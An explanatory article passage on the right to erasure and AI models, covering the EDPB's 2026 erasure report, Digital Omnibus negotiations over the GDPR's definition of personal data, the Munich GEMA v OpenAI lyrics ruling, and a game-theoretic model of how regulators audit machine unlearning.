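Many organisations have trouble with erasure even before a model is tested. In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how 764 organisations handle erasure requests, according to IDPC's *Information and Data Protection Commissioner welcomes publication* (2026), a notice from the Maltese authority. The results are in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), adopted on 10 February. The EDPB chose the subject because people often use this right and often complain about how organisations respond.

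TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 3-17 Feb 2026* (2026) reports that some organisations had no internal procedure for erasure requests, or only an incomplete one. Others anonymised data instead of deleting it, with mixed success. A retailer with no procedure may never find a customer's conversation, let alone the copies in its training files, and a good removal audit cannot make up for that. Matheson's *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure* reports that nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and that the joint action for 2026 concerns transparency rather than erasure.

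The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists a new definition of personal data among the proposed changes to the GDPR. Under this definition, information could be personal data for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable way to identify the person. For example, a company that hosts the retailer's model might argue that the weights are not personal data for it, even if they are for the retailer.

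The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, have resisted the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft dated 20 February, dropped it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In March, *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, described the provisions on AI development as unresolved. A draft of 21 May left out three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, including the new definition, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May on a separate proposal about AI rules, but the GDPR amendments were still before the Council in June. The existing definition applies unless the Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

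### Song lyrics in Munich

Copyright courts have also considered whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music-rights society. Lemley and Cooper report that the court found ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, which appeared in its outputs. A British court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images.

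The evidence in the Munich case came from a simple extraction test. The court compared the lyrics of nine songs in the training data with ChatGPT's responses to plain requests, and reasoned that texts this long and complex could not match by chance. This was a first-instance judgment, open to appeal. The reasoning is consistent with the experiments by Cooper and colleagues, in which long exact matches were almost never false alarms. It would be less convincing for one short line of a chorus.

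Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, while the GDPR protects information about a person, however it is worded. If a retailer's model reproduces a refund letter that contains no customer details, this may raise a copyright question but discloses no personal data. The model could also disclose a customer's phone number in a newly written sentence, without copying anyone's creative work. A test that counts matching words would flag the letter but could miss the phone number.

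Copyright and data protection law require different evidence. A songwriter can win a copyright case by showing that a model reproduces one song. A developer that claims its model is anonymous under data protection law has to show that extraction is very unlikely for everyone in the training data, which no single test can establish. Membership inference also matters for data protection, because it may reveal that someone was a patient or a debtor, but it does not show that a model contains a copy of a song.

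Lemley and Cooper explain that under US law, if a model's weights count as a copy of a song, downloading the model to a company's server would make another copy, even if nobody ever asked the model for the song. Users who kept an old open-weight model might therefore face a copyright problem that a new release from the developer would not solve.

### How often should a regulator check?

Developers know that authorities cannot inspect every removal. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this situation as a game between an auditor and a company that uses approximate unlearning. The company chooses the ε of its unlearning guarantee, where a smaller ε means more thorough removal but a worse model. The auditor chooses how many tests to run and fines the company if the model fails any of them.

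The company's loss of performance in the game is

Gη²/ε

where η is the share of the training data that people want removed and G depends on the model. If that share doubles, the loss at the same ε becomes four times as large. The company then has a reason to choose a larger ε and remove the data less thoroughly, which also makes the violation easier to detect. The researchers conclude that the auditor can sometimes run fewer tests when requests increase. They also find that announcing the amount of testing in advance is more cost-effective than keeping it secret, because the company can adjust to a known risk of being caught.

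These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. The formula comes from an upper limit on the loss for strongly convex models, which neural networks are not, although Lin and colleagues also checked the relationship with ε in experiments. Most removal methods for language models have no guaranteed ε. The game also assumes that repeated tests are independent, but several membership tests on one model may all miss the same record.

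Failing a company after a single bad result also creates false alarms. If each test wrongly rejects 5% of proper removals, about 40% of proper removals will fail at least one of ten independent tests.
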